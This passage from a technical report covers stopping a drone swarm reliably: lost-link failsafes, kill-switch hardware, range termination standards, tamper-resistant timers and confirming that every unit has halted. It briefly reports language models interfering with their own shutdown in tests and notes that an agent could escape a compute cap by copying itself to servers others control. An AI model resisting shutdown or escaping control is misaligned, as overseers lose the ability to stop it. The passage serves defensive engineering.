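Returning stops the mission straight away, which may be all the operator wants. But it sends 100 drones through the same airspace towards the same small area, and it requires a working position fix. If several failures trigger different behaviours, PX4 takes the most severe action, so a drone that should return for one failure and land for another will land. This is a good rule for a swarm because the result doesn't depend on which failure the drone detected first.

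ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a full set of such rules for fixed-wing aircraft. The developers wrote them for the Outback Challenge, a competition that cared more about keeping aircraft inside a fixed area than about saving them:

- If the aircraft receives no heartbeat message from the ground station for ten seconds (the default), it jumps to a part of its flight plan that the pilot has prepared for this case. For the 2014 competition, that meant loitering for two minutes and then returning to the airfield.
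- If it loses its satellite position for three seconds, it jumps to a different part of the plan, such as loitering for 30 seconds before heading back.
- If it loses both at once, it terminates the flight immediately, provided the pilot has enabled this option.
- If it crosses its geofence, the boundary of the permitted area, it also terminates the flight.

Termination here means setting the control surfaces to their limits and cutting the throttle, so that the aircraft spins into the ground, and it is irreversible. The rule for losing both the link and the position makes sense because an aircraft that has lost only its link can still navigate, and one that has lost only its position can still take instructions. An aircraft that has lost both may go anywhere. But one jammer can block both signals, so an enemy could use this rule to crash the aircraft.

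The aircraft terminates only if the pilot has set one parameter to 42, or to 43 for a type that can land vertically instead. With any other value, the autopilot sends a message that termination is called for but keeps flying. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the corresponding page for copters, lists an option that lets a copter on an automatic mission continue after it loses contact with the ground station. Two drones with the same software may therefore respond to lost contact in opposite ways, so the settings need care.

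A heartbeat is also weaker than a permit. It contains no time of issue, so the aircraft starts its timeout when the heartbeat arrives, and without message signing anyone with a suitable radio can send one. It shows that the ground station is switched on, not that a person wants the flight to continue. ArduPilot warns that heartbeats test only one direction of the link. An operator who has lost all telemetry may assume the aircraft is flying home when it is still receiving heartbeats and continuing its mission.

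By default, the aircraft resumes its mission when the heartbeats return. This is sensible after a gap in coverage but dangerous after a deliberate halt, because switching the ground station back on could unintentionally restart the mission. The pilot can change a setting to prevent this. In a swarm that uses permits, a drone should probably resume by itself only while it is still hovering. Once it has landed, people may be standing next to it, so someone should have to restart it by hand.

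### What the rules require when the link fails

Military rules restrict what a weapon may attack after losing contact, but they don't generally require it to stop. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that no authorized operator has chosen when communications are degraded or lost. It may still attack a target that an operator chose before the link failed. The 2023 revision requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. In a communications blackout, a weapon that can't meet those limits can only break off, so the requirement works rather like a long permit loaded before launch.

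Civil aviation rules focus on the danger to other people. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which covers small drones, requires the pilot to ensure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason, but doesn't prescribe how the aircraft should behave. The same rules require a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a separate Part 108 to make such flights routine.

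European rules are more specific. Drones in the EU's product classes C1 to C3 must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. Flights beyond visual line of sight usually need an authorization based on a risk assessment, or must follow a standard scenario with fixed conditions. A drone that returns, lands or comes down by parachute when it loses its link can satisfy these rules, but continuing the mission is much harder to justify.

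States have discussed similar requirements for weapons at the UN, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), proposed that states should ensure timely deactivation of lethal autonomous weapons "and/or" build in mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The first option corresponds to a halt order and the second to an expiring permit. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with only a radio-controlled off switch would comply, even though a jammer could disable the switch. The draft also suggested limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate.

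The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 after cutting much of the draft, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that they removed a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record, before the adoption, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A permit that an operator renews every few seconds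 comes close to such control, so on Turkey's reading the report doesn't require such a permit.

The experts' report does not bind any state by itself. At the review conference in November 2026, countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate" and that the future instrument has no settled legal status. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a rule on deactivation.

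States have accepted such rules for simpler weapons. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol to the convention that governs the present talks covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

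## Making the order bind: cut-off hardware inside each unit

A halt order and an expired permit both rely on the drone's own software to stop the motors. If that software has crashed or an enemy has rewritten it, no message can make the drone stop. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, suggests that a more capable "mother" drone could take control of one that behaves erratically and keep it from crashing into a crowd. This might work if the fault is in a sensor, but compromised software can block the takeover.

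To stop such a drone, a device has to bypass the controller and cut off something the drone can't fly without, such as the current to its motors. The device needs its own receiver and power supply, and the controller must have no way to disable it. Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a unit controlled by one also needs independent cut-off hardware.

### The Army's kill switch

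*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a device of this kind that the US Army Research Laboratory built for testing groups of drones. The laboratory's safety rules required a separate operator and observer for every aircraft, which was impractical for large groups. With many drones in the air, people might also be unable to tell which one was misbehaving. The laboratory therefore wanted one person to be able to disable any drone, or all of them at once.

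Each drone carries a box with its own radio, battery and microcontroller. The microcontroller operates a cut-off switch (an electrical relay) in the wire that powers the flight controller. The system works as follows:

1. The ground station broadcasts a one-byte heartbeat request 6.67 times a second, and each box replies with its number.
2. When the operator turns on "kill all", the station also broadcasts a one-byte kill command at the same rate until the operator turns it off.
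3. A box that receives the command opens its cut-off switch and sends back a one-byte confirmation.
4. A "revive all" command closes the switches again.

At this rate, the 88 broadcasts that 100 drones need when nine tenths of messages are lost at random would take about 13 seconds.

Marshall and Everson bench-tested eight boxes with indicator lights in place of the cut-off switches, and all eight responded within a fraction of a second. They then took three boxes to a field, including one on a real drone that stood on the ground with its rotors turning. That box cut power to the flight controller in a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the motor speed controllers had a separate power supply. Another box still responded from a truck 664 metres away, although its heartbeat dropped out for a few seconds at a time until the team adjusted the antenna.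 They did not test the system in flight.

During a 2.5-second delay, a drone flying at ten metres per second could travel 25 metres, and about 32 more while falling from a height of 50 metres. Cutting the motor current directly would require a switch that can carry far more current, but it would avoid the delay and be harder to bypass. In the Army's arrangement, a compromised second computer with its own power supply might be able to keep the motors running after the flight controller had shut down.

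The message format contains no signature or order number. Unless the radios encrypt their traffic, anyone with a similar radio on the same settings could bring down every drone. That risk may be acceptable on a guarded test range, but not near an enemy. The format also allows only 15 individual addresses, and every drone must receive the ground station's signal directly. The radios can form a mesh, but Marshall and Everson left mesh networking for future work.

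The cut-off switch stays closed if the box loses its link or its power, so a fault in the box can't crash a healthy drone. But this also means the drone keeps flying if an enemy jams the link or the box's battery runs flat. If the battery fails after the box has cut the drone's power, the flight controller gets its power back. It normally restarts with the motors disarmed, but that depends on software that an enemy may have changed.

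The confirmations were less reliable than the kill commands. When many boxes replied at once, the ground station might receive only some of the replies, for example four out of eight, apparently at random. The cut-offs still worked promptly. Marshall and Everson thought a reply would very likely get through at least once in 15 attempts, which take just over two seconds, but they recommended a different radio for more than eight drones.

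### What test ranges require

Test ranges use similar devices, called flight termination systems, to stop rockets, missiles and drones that go off course. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common requirements for US ranges, which can adapt them to each vehicle. They are much stricter than the Army laboratory's design:

| | Army kill switch | RCC 319 |
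|---|---|---|
| Receivers | One per drone | Normally two, physically separate |
| Command | One byte | "Arm", then "terminate" |
| Delay | A fraction of a second, plus about 2.5 seconds for the rotors | At most 250 milliseconds at most ranges |
| After a lost link | The drone keeps flying | Automatic termination is an option |
| Reversal | "Revive all" restores power | None |
| Reliability | No figure | At least 0.999, with 95% confidence |

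Under RCC 319, no single failure may disable the termination system. Its two halves need separate power sources, cables and connectors, but they may share passive parts such as an antenna. Small drones may not have room for all this, but the standard lets ranges approve simpler systems for small vehicles case by case. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot can use its ordinary control link as the second path.

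The termination signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs in 95% of directions around the vehicle. This margin helps when an aircraft banks and its body blocks part of the signal. It offers limited protection against a jammer, because the receiver only has to reject interfering signals with less than 80% of the order's power. In the earlier jamming example, the noise at Drone 17 was 40 times as strong as the order.

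A range can also require a fail-safe that terminates the flight if the receiver loses power or receives no valid signal for a set time. Designers can connect the two receivers so that the fail-safe triggers only after both detect a failure. One broken receiver then can't crash the vehicle, but a jammer can still trigger the fail-safe by blocking both.

RCC 319 also covers autonomous termination systems, which end the flight without a command if the vehicle leaves its permitted area or behaves erratically. They need at least two independent tracking sources, so that one false position can't trigger or prevent termination. Such a system could keep a compromised drone inside a harbour even under total jamming. The operator would still need a halt order to stop a drone that stayed inside the boundary.

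### A false termination

Hardware that can override a compromised controller can also bring down a healthy drone. The US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a $45 million reconnaissance drone, this way on 29 March 1999. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, another team had been trying out the termination command for a different Global Hawk test. The drone shut down its engine, set its flaps for a spiral, rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived into the California desert.

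That team was more than 250 kilometres away, but the drone was high enough to receive its signal, as the programme manager told the aviation journalist Norris. According to FlightGlobal, the two ranges did not coordinate their frequencies in daily operations because the rules required coordination only within a single training area. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the drone received both the arm and the destruct commands. The other team had sent both, so requiring two commands didn't help.

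After this crash and another false termination in 2001, US ranges developed an encrypted system. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes its messages, which identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and include a counter that helps the receiver reject false commands. The vehicle number alone would probably have prevented the Global Hawk crash. In October 2007, the system terminated a missile in flight.

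The system uses Triple DES, a shared-key cipher, so, like MAVLink's message signing, it is weak against an enemy who captures a receiver. Tow and Arce mention keeping the equipment in locked cabinets and controlled rooms, but drones that may land in enemy territory need the digital signatures described earlier.

### Stopping all 100

Reliability requirements for one vehicle can be misleading for a swarm. TII cites researchers at the University of Bristol who found that existing safety standards focus on individual robots. Suppose each drone's cut-off works with probability *r*, and failures are independent. All *n* drones then stop with probability *r*^*n*:

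| Chance that each drone stops | Chance that all 100 stop | Chance that all 250 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99.75% |

To find the reliability each drone needs, let ε be the acceptable chance that at least one keeps flying. Then

*r*^*n* ≥ 1 − ε

*r* ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/*n*) ≈ 1 − ε/*n*.

For a 99.9% chance of stopping all 100 drones, each cut-off can fail only about once in 100,000 uses. For 250 drones, the limit is about once in 250,000.

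To show with 95% confidence that a cut-off is at least 99.9% reliable, engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure, the smallest *m* for which 0.999^*m* ≤ 0.05. Under Range Commanders Council guidance, the reliability requirement is normally considered met without thousands of trials if the design, component tests and pre-flight checks comply with the standard, so the 0.999 is partly a matter of engineering judgement.

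A swarm can collect test results faster than a single vehicle. If 100 drones each test their cut-off before every flight, they complete 3,000 tests in 30 missions. Demonstrating a reliability of 0.99999 would still take about 300,000 tests, or 3,000 missions. Ground tests also miss failures caused by cold, vibration or a weak signal in flight.

Adding a second cut-off to each drone makes a failed shutdown much less likely if the two devices fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail once in a million, and all 100 drones stop with probability 99.99%. But a single cause can disable both devices, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both may run software with the same defect, contain switches from the same faulty batch or have batteries that fail in the cold.

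Suppose a share β of each cut-off's failures affects both, and each fails with probability *q*. The chance that neither works is roughly

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.001 and β = 5%, this is about 0.000051. The second cut-off reduces the risk by a factor of about 20, not 1,000. The chance that at least one of 100 drones keeps flying is then 0.5%, and reducing that chance to 0.1% requires β below about 0.9%.

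RCC 319 calls for separating duplicate components and, where possible, mounting them in different orientations, so that one shock is less likely to break both. It also requires that no credible software fault could disable both redundant autonomous systems. The standard suggests adding an independent circuit that terminates the flight if critical parts, such as the processors, stop working properly.

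A defect can also affect every drone in the swarm. In a swarm of 100 drones, if each cut-off fails independently once in 1,000 uses, about one halt in ten leaves at least one drone flying, and usually only one. If all failures come from a shared defect, only one halt in 1,000 fails, but all 100 drones keep flying. An average of 0.1 drones per halt keep flying in both cases, but the shared defect is generally more dangerous because people can keep clear of one drone much more easily than 100. Giving half the drones a cut-off of a different design would probably limit such a failure to 50 drones.

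### Hard and soft stops over people

The Army kill switch makes a drone crash, which Marshall and Everson consider better than letting it fly out of the test area. RCC 319 allows a crash only if the falling vehicle doesn't endanger a protected area. Range operators can clear the ground beforehand, but a swarm over a city may have people beneath it.

A two-kilogram drone that falls 50 metres hits the ground with about 1,000 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute, descending at five metres per second, it hits with only 25 joules. But the parachute needs enough height to open, and a wind of five metres per second would carry the drone 50 metres sideways during a ten-second descent.

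The density of people beneath the drones matters too. Suppose each falling drone endangers anyone within an area of one square metre. If there is one person per 100 square metres, 100 falling drones would hit one person on average. In a packed crowd, most of the drones would hit somebody.

A soft stop is much safer, but it has to work when the main controller doesn't. One solution is a second, very simple flight controller that takes over the motors and lands the drone. It has its own sensors because a shared sensor could mislead both controllers. The second controller adds weight and cost, and the drone may still land on a road.

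For most emergencies over people, the operator should probably order a soft stop first and use the hard stop only on drones that don't obey. A landing from 50 metres takes about 25 seconds, so any drone still in the air after 30 seconds has either not received the order or not followed it. The operator can then cut power to that drone without dropping 99 working ones. If the cut-off is on a separate radio channel, like the emergency channel in the DARPA trials, it may work even when the soft-stop order didn't get through.

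If a drone is diving at somebody, the operator can't wait 30 seconds. If it is flying over a crowd towards an empty field, it may be safer to wait a few seconds before cutting its power.

### Timers that software cannot extend

Hostile software can ignore an expired permit, and it can keep resetting an ordinary watchdog timer forever.

In *The Grenade Timer*, Stajano and Anderson (2000) proposed a timer to stop untrusted programs from monopolizing cheap microcontrollers. The operating system sets the timer, starts it and hands control to the program. The program can end the countdown early, but nothing can cancel or extend it. At zero, the timer resets the processor and control returns to the operating system.

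If such a timer were wired to cut the motor current, it could limit a drone to 40 minutes of flight even if an enemy had rewritten its software. A halt order could trigger it sooner. But the timer would also cut the motors of a healthy drone delayed by a headwind, so the normal software should land the drone several minutes before the deadline.

In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues describe a more flexible timer that can be extended only by a cryptographically protected message from the administrator. This is effectively an expiring permit enforced by hardware. When the timer runs out, the device resets and runs protected start-up code before any other software. Hardware locks prevent the main software from altering that code until the next reset.

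CIDER, a system built by Xu and colleagues, lets an administrator force a device to run chosen software within a limited time, even after an attacker has taken it over. They implemented it on three existing boards, ranging from a small microcontroller to a much more capable computer, and found that it barely affected performance. In their example, traffic lights could flash red until someone repairs the software.

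A traffic light can flash red while its controller restarts, but a multicopter starts to fall. Its start-up code would have to regain control almost immediately, or a second controller would have to keep the drone level. CIDER also runs about 23,000 lines of code on each device, partly because it can download and install repairs. A timer that only cuts the motor current could be much simpler, with fewer places for a serious bug.

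*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* describes Lazarus, a successor that runs the timer inside TrustZone, a protected area of some ARM processors. This avoids a separate timer chip, but the timer then shares a processor with the software it must control. For a drone, a separate circuit is probably worth the few extra grams.

### When an enemy has the hardware

These timers protect against hostile software, but Xu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. Someone with a captured drone could bypass the Army's cut-off switch with a short piece of wire.

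Designers can make the cut-off harder to bypass by sealing it and the motor electronics together in resin, so that an enemy has to rebuild the circuit. A sensor can erase the drone's keys when someone opens the case. The drone must then be unable to start without those keys, because otherwise erasing them could leave the enemy with a working drone that no longer accepts halt orders.

Tamper resistance can be temporary. If an enemy needs two days to modify a drone and the mission lasts 40 minutes, the modified drone can't rejoin that mission. Inspecting drones and changing their keys between missions would keep it out of the next one. An enemy can also throw away the electronics and keep only the frame and motors. Any protection inside the original electronics would then be useless, and the operator would have to treat the rebuilt drone like any other hostile aircraft.

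Before launch, the operator can use remote attestation to check what software each drone is running. In Xu and colleagues' design:

1. Each device contains a secret 256-bit number. After a reset, trusted start-up code reads it and calculates a hash of the installed software.
2. The code uses the secret and the hash to create a signing key, and certifies which software the key belongs to. It then makes the secret inaccessible until the next reset.
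3. The operator sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key. The certificate shows the operator which software the device started.

Attestation can reveal software altered before the drone started, but it may miss an attack that takes over the running program afterwards. It also can't detect a wire bypassing the cut-off switch. Even if it identifies a compromised drone, it doesn't stop the drone. As Xu and colleagues explain, attestation identifies the software on a device, whereas CIDER lets the administrator choose that software.

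Checking a whole swarm in flight is difficult over poor links. If half of all messages are lost, checking 100 drones takes about 400 attempts, because each check needs a message to get through in both directions. A drone that doesn't answer may be compromised or just behind a building. Drones could check their neighbours and report only the results, but compromised drones could then report one another as sound. It is better to check every drone on the ground, over a good link, and issue flight permits only to those that pass.

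### Limits that need no cooperation

Even if an enemy has bypassed every cut-off, a drone can fly only as long as its energy lasts, and this limit doesn't depend on a radio link, a secret key or untampered software. A multicopter with 20 minutes of battery left and an airspeed of 15 metres per second can travel at most 18 kilometres in still air, or 30 with a tailwind of 10 metres per second.

The operator can reduce how long a drone can keep flying by fitting a smaller battery. For example, a drone on a 15-minute inspection could carry enough energy for 20 minutes instead of 40. But a smaller reserve makes a working drone more likely to run out of power in a headwind.

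A compromised drone can remain dangerous for longer than its battery lets it fly, because it could land on a roof, turn off most of its electronics and take off again the next day. A ground robot could wait even longer, and one with solar panels or access to a charger might never run out of power. The operator should therefore lock the charging stations when the swarm halts. Fuel limits large aircraft even less, since a Global Hawk can fly for more than a day.

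Limiting the munitions each drone carries also limits the damage compromised drones can do. Eight compromised drones with one bomb each can drop at most eight bombs, although they can still ram people or vehicles. Drones that only scout or relay messages don't need weapons.

Software agents need processors, so whoever runs the servers can cap the agents' computing time or cut the power. This works even if an agent ignores every order, as long as it hasn't copied itself to servers that someone else controls.

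## Knowing whether every unit has stopped

Before people walk onto the field, the operator needs to know that all 100 drones have stopped. One reply from each drone would be enough, and the Two Generals' problem doesn't apply, because the drones don't need to know that their replies arrived. But every reply has to cross the same bad links as the order, often under worse conditions, because landed drones have weaker links and a hard stop may have smashed the radio. A drone that doesn't reply may have stopped, broken up, flown out of range or carried on with its mission.

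### Two drones that went silent

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a US Army reconnaissance drone, and lost contact with it almost immediately. According to Stars and Stripes, a search found nothing, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, about 1,000 kilometres away.

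The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point when it loses its link. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told the newspaper that this programming may have failed and that the drone probably kept flying in whatever direction it last pointed. That can't fully explain its path, because radar data show that it flew east and then turned sharply north.

The Army's guess was plausible. In August 2017, a Predator crew permanently lost contact with its drone about 90 minutes into a mission, and that drone did crash, according to Air Combat Command. Neither crew could have known from the loss of contact alone whether its drone had crashed.

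The US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base by itself, but it flew more than 30 kilometres the wrong way and entered restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it came within about 40 miles of the city. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that it flew unguided for more than half an hour. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly.

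The lost-link software that should land a drone when it loses contact failed in the Fire Scout and probably in the Shadow, so an operator can't safely assume that silent drones have stopped. The Fire Scout case also shows that it is worth trying a second ground station before concluding anything from a drone's silence.

### Slow units and dead ones

The usual failure detector keeps a list of units that it suspects of having crashed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe a simple one:

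1. Every unit regularly broadcasts "I am alive".
2. A monitor suspects any unit that it hasn't heard from within a time limit.
3. If a suspected unit is heard from again, the monitor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the limit for that unit.

If messages can take arbitrarily long, the monitor may go on making mistakes forever, because a crashed unit and a very slow one look the same. If delays have a maximum, even an unknown one, the monitor's time limit eventually exceeds it and the mistakes end, although nobody can tell when that has happened. A known maximum makes the detector perfect, provided that no message is ever lost. Suppose a message takes at most 50 milliseconds to arrive and a working drone replies within 100 milliseconds of receiving a query. A drone whose reply hasn't arrived 200 milliseconds after the query was sent has crashed. If the link can lose messages, a missing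 reply is evidence of a crash but doesn't prove it.

Even a perfect detector reports only whether a drone's computer is running, but the operator needs to know whether the drone is still moving. A properly halted drone keeps its radio on and looks healthy, while one whose computer has crashed may still have its motors turning. The message therefore has to include the drone's state, such as "stopped under order 7".

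Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a software toolkit that forces any machine it suspects of having crashed to shut down. Even a mistaken suspicion then becomes true, but it shuts down a working machine, so Isis has to wait longer before suspecting one. An expiring permit has much the same effect in a swarm. With the ten-second permit and the 25-second landing from earlier, every honest drone whose software works is on the ground about 35 seconds after the last renewal, whether or not it replies.

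### Why replies collide

Flooding the halt order takes only 100 transmissions because every relay sends the same message. The 100 replies are all different, and they must all reach one receiver. In the ten-by-ten grid, a reply travels about five hops on average, so collecting them takes about 500 transmissions even if none fails. Every reply makes its last hop from one of the operator's four neighbours.

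If the drones all reply as soon as they stop, their transmissions collide, as the Army laboratory found when its ground station missed half the replies from eight boxes. Engineers call this reply implosion. Suppose all 100 drones are in direct range and each picks one of 100 time slots at random. Each reply has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of having a slot to itself, so about 37 get through in the first round. If the operator then broadcasts a list of the drones it has heard and only the others try again, about 34 more get through in the second round, 22 in the third and 7 in the fourth. With ten-millisecond slots, the four rounds take about four seconds and typically leave at most one drone unheard.

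Giving every drone its own time slot avoids collisions but requires synchronized clocks. *An end-to-end reliable multicast protocol using polling for scaleability* has the sender poll the receivers at planned times, so that replies arrive no faster than it can handle them. For 100 drones, either method is probably good enough when the operator can hear them all directly.

### Counting inside the swarm

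In a larger swarm, the units can form a tree with the operator at its root. Each unit adds itself to the totals from its branches and sends the sum to its parent. Every unit sends just one short message, but a lost message removes a whole branch from the count. *Tributaries and Deltas* (Manjhi, Nath and Gibbons, 2005) reports that loss rates of up to 30% were common in wireless sensor networks and that a tree could easily lose 85% of the readings. At a 30% loss rate, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of readings from units five hops away would arrive, which is roughly consistent with that figure.

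The operator should therefore have the tree count stopped units, because a lost branch then makes the halt look less complete than it is. If the tree counted active units, the same loss could hide 20 drones that are still flying.

Sending each total along several paths prevents most of these losses, but a unit may be counted twice, and a landed drone counted twice can hide one that is still flying. *Synopsis diffusion for robust aggregation in sensor networks* (Nath, Gibbons and colleagues, 2004) describes summaries that can be sent along several paths without double-counting. These summaries give only approximate counts, with an error of about 12% in an experiment by Manjhi and colleagues. That error may be acceptable for average temperatures, but it is too large to distinguish 97 stopped drones from 100.

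Gossip can produce a count without a tree. *Gossip-based Aggregation in Large Dynamic Networks* (Jelasity, Montresor and Babaoglu, 2005) describes a method in which units repeatedly pair up at random and each replace their number with the pair's average. If each stopped drone starts with 1 and each active drone with 0, every number approaches the share of drones that have stopped. The variance of these numbers shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 per round, so if 97 of 100 drones have stopped, nine rounds reduce the typical error in the count to about a tenth of a drone.

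This share covers only the drones that take part. If three of 100 drones are out of contact, the other 97 will agree that 100% have stopped. The swarm must therefore also count its members, which it can do by giving one drone a 1 and the others a 0, then averaging the values. The average is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of drones taking part, so a result of 1/97 means that three are missing. During a partition, each side counts only its own members.

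Losing a reply does more damage than losing a request. Suppose Drone A has 1 and Drone B has 0. A sends its number, and B replies with 0 and changes its own number to ½. If the reply is lost, A keeps its 1 and the total rises from 1 to 1½. In simulations by Jelasity and colleagues with 100,000 units, heavy message loss made the estimated network size wrong by several orders of magnitude. Running many counts in parallel and discarding the highest and lowest thirds helped considerably. In a test on real computers, with 20 parallel counts and 3% to 8% of messages lost, the estimates closely tracked the size of a network of up to 6,000 simulated units.

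A simpler option for a swarm of 100 is for each drone to keep a list of 100 bits, one per drone. Each drone sets its own bit when it stops and adds any bits set in the lists it receives from others. The list takes 13 bytes, receiving it twice does no harm, and bits are never cleared, so it can spread by anti-entropy as dependably as the halt order. The operator can also see from the list which drones have not been reported as stopped.

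### Detecting that all activity has ended

The relays can also track completion as they pass the order on. Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, describe a method in which every message eventually gets an answer. Adapted to a halt order, it works like this:

1. A drone that receives the order remembers the sender as its parent, stops, and passes the order on.
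2. It answers any further copies of the order straight away.
3. It counts how many of its own messages are still unanswered.
4. Once it has stopped and that number is zero, it answers its parent.

The drones that have not yet answered their parent always form a tree with the operator at its root. A drone can leave the tree only when it has no children left, so when the operator receives the answer to its message, the tree is empty and every drone that joined it has stopped. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that this answer never comes too early and always comes eventually.

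The proof assumes that no message is lost. If one answer is lost or one drone crashes, the operator waits forever and can't tell that the other 99 have stopped. A drone that was out of range of all the others may also never have been in the tree, because no neighbour knew to send it the order, so the operator still needs a list of all the drones launched.

Software agents raise another difficulty, because a stopped agent can start again when a job reaches it. Suppose the operator checks Agent B, which is idle. Agent A then sends B a job and finishes, and the operator finds A idle too. Both reports are true, but B is about to start work. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, solve this by recording messages in transit as well as the agents' states:

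1. One agent records its own state and then sends a marker to each agent it can message, before sending anything else.
2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state, records that link as empty, and sends out markers in the same way.
3. For each other incoming link, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that link's marker.

If the combined record shows only idle agents and no jobs in transit, all work had ended by the time the snapshot was complete. If it shows any activity, work was still going on when the snapshot began but may have ended since. These conclusions hold only if idleness is permanent, so a resume order would undermine them. The links must also deliver every message in order, which is realistic in a data centre but not over a jammed radio.

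The operator doesn't need a snapshot if the drones accept no resume order. A drone that has landed stays landed, so the operator can collect 100 reports at 100 different times and add them up. The same is true of agents that refuse all new jobs after a halt.

### Reports from compromised units

One compromised unit can falsify most of these counts. In a tree, it can falsely report that all 20 drones in its branch have stopped. In Dijkstra and Scholten's method, it can answer its parent without passing the order on. In the shared list, it can set all 100 bits.

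Gossip averaging is just as fragile. If a drone sends a false 7 instead of a 1, its partner's number rises by 3, enough to turn a count of 97 into 100. Rejecting numbers above 1 would not be enough, because a drone that always sends 1 and never changes its own number would still raise the average in every round. Jelasity and colleagues leave such behaviour out of their analysis.

If each drone signs its own report, including the mission and order numbers, a relay can suppress other drones' reports but can't invent them. Suppressing reports only lowers the count of stopped drones, so the operator may treat a stopped drone as still active. At 80 bytes each, 100 signed reports take 8 kilobytes, compared with 13 bytes for the list. The operator can use the list for a quick estimate, then check the signed reports before letting anyone onto the field.

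A signature cannot prevent a compromised drone from falsely reporting that it has stopped. If up to 8 of the 100 drones may be compromised, 97 signed confirmations prove only that at least 89 have stopped.

### Three silent drones

Suppose the operator receives 97 confirmations and trusts them all. Whether the other three are still flying depends on three probabilities:

- *m*, the chance that a drone missed the order;
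- *r*, the chance that none of a stopped drone's replies gets through;
- *s*, the chance that the operator hears nothing from a drone that is still active.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a silent drone is still active is

*ms* / (*ms* + (1 − *m*)*r*).

Suppose half of all replies fail, independently, and each stopped drone sends five. Then the chance that all five fail is *r* = (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Suppose also that active drones are always silent (*s* = 1), as the Shadow was.

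| Chance that a drone missed the order | Chance that a given silent drone is active | Chance that at least one of the three is | The same, with ten replies per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 88% |
| 1% | 24% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 63% | 95% | Practically certain |

If each drone sends five replies, about three in 100 would be silent even if every drone had stopped, so 97 confirmations out of 100 are no cause for alarm if the order almost certainly got through. If 1% of drones miss the order, however, the same 97 confirmations mean that at least one drone is more likely than not still flying. Silence is more worrying when each drone sends more replies. With ten, a stopped drone would be silent only about once in 1,000 cases, so lost replies probably don't explain three silent drones out of 100.

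Listening for position reports can reassure the operator. If the operator would still hear position reports from nine out of ten active drones, *s* is 0.1, and the 24% in the table falls to 3%.

The calculation is least reliable when the same obstacle blocks both the order and the replies. In the earlier example, a drone in a cellar had an 83% chance of missing the order, and 99% of messages to it failed. If its replies fail as often, all five will almost certainly be lost. The operator then learns little from its silence, which raises the estimate only from 83% to 84%. The operator should therefore look at where each silent drone was last seen instead of applying one average to all three.

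### Evidence from outside the swarm

Radar and cameras that the operator controls don't depend on the drones' radios or on the accuracy of their reports. If a radar that detects 95% of flying drones in the area finds none, the 57% chance that at least one of the three is active falls to about 5%, assuming the radar's misses are independent of the radio failures. Radar can also expose a compromised drone that reports landing while it is still flying.

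Radar can also lose a drone that is still flying. The Civil Air Patrol's radar data cover about 640 kilometres of the Shadow's flight, ending where it entered the mountains near the Colorado border, but it flew more than 350 kilometres further. When a drone is out of sight, its endurance still limits the search area. At the average speed in the radar track, about 125 kilometres an hour, a Shadow with nine hours of fuel could be anywhere within about 1,100 kilometres.

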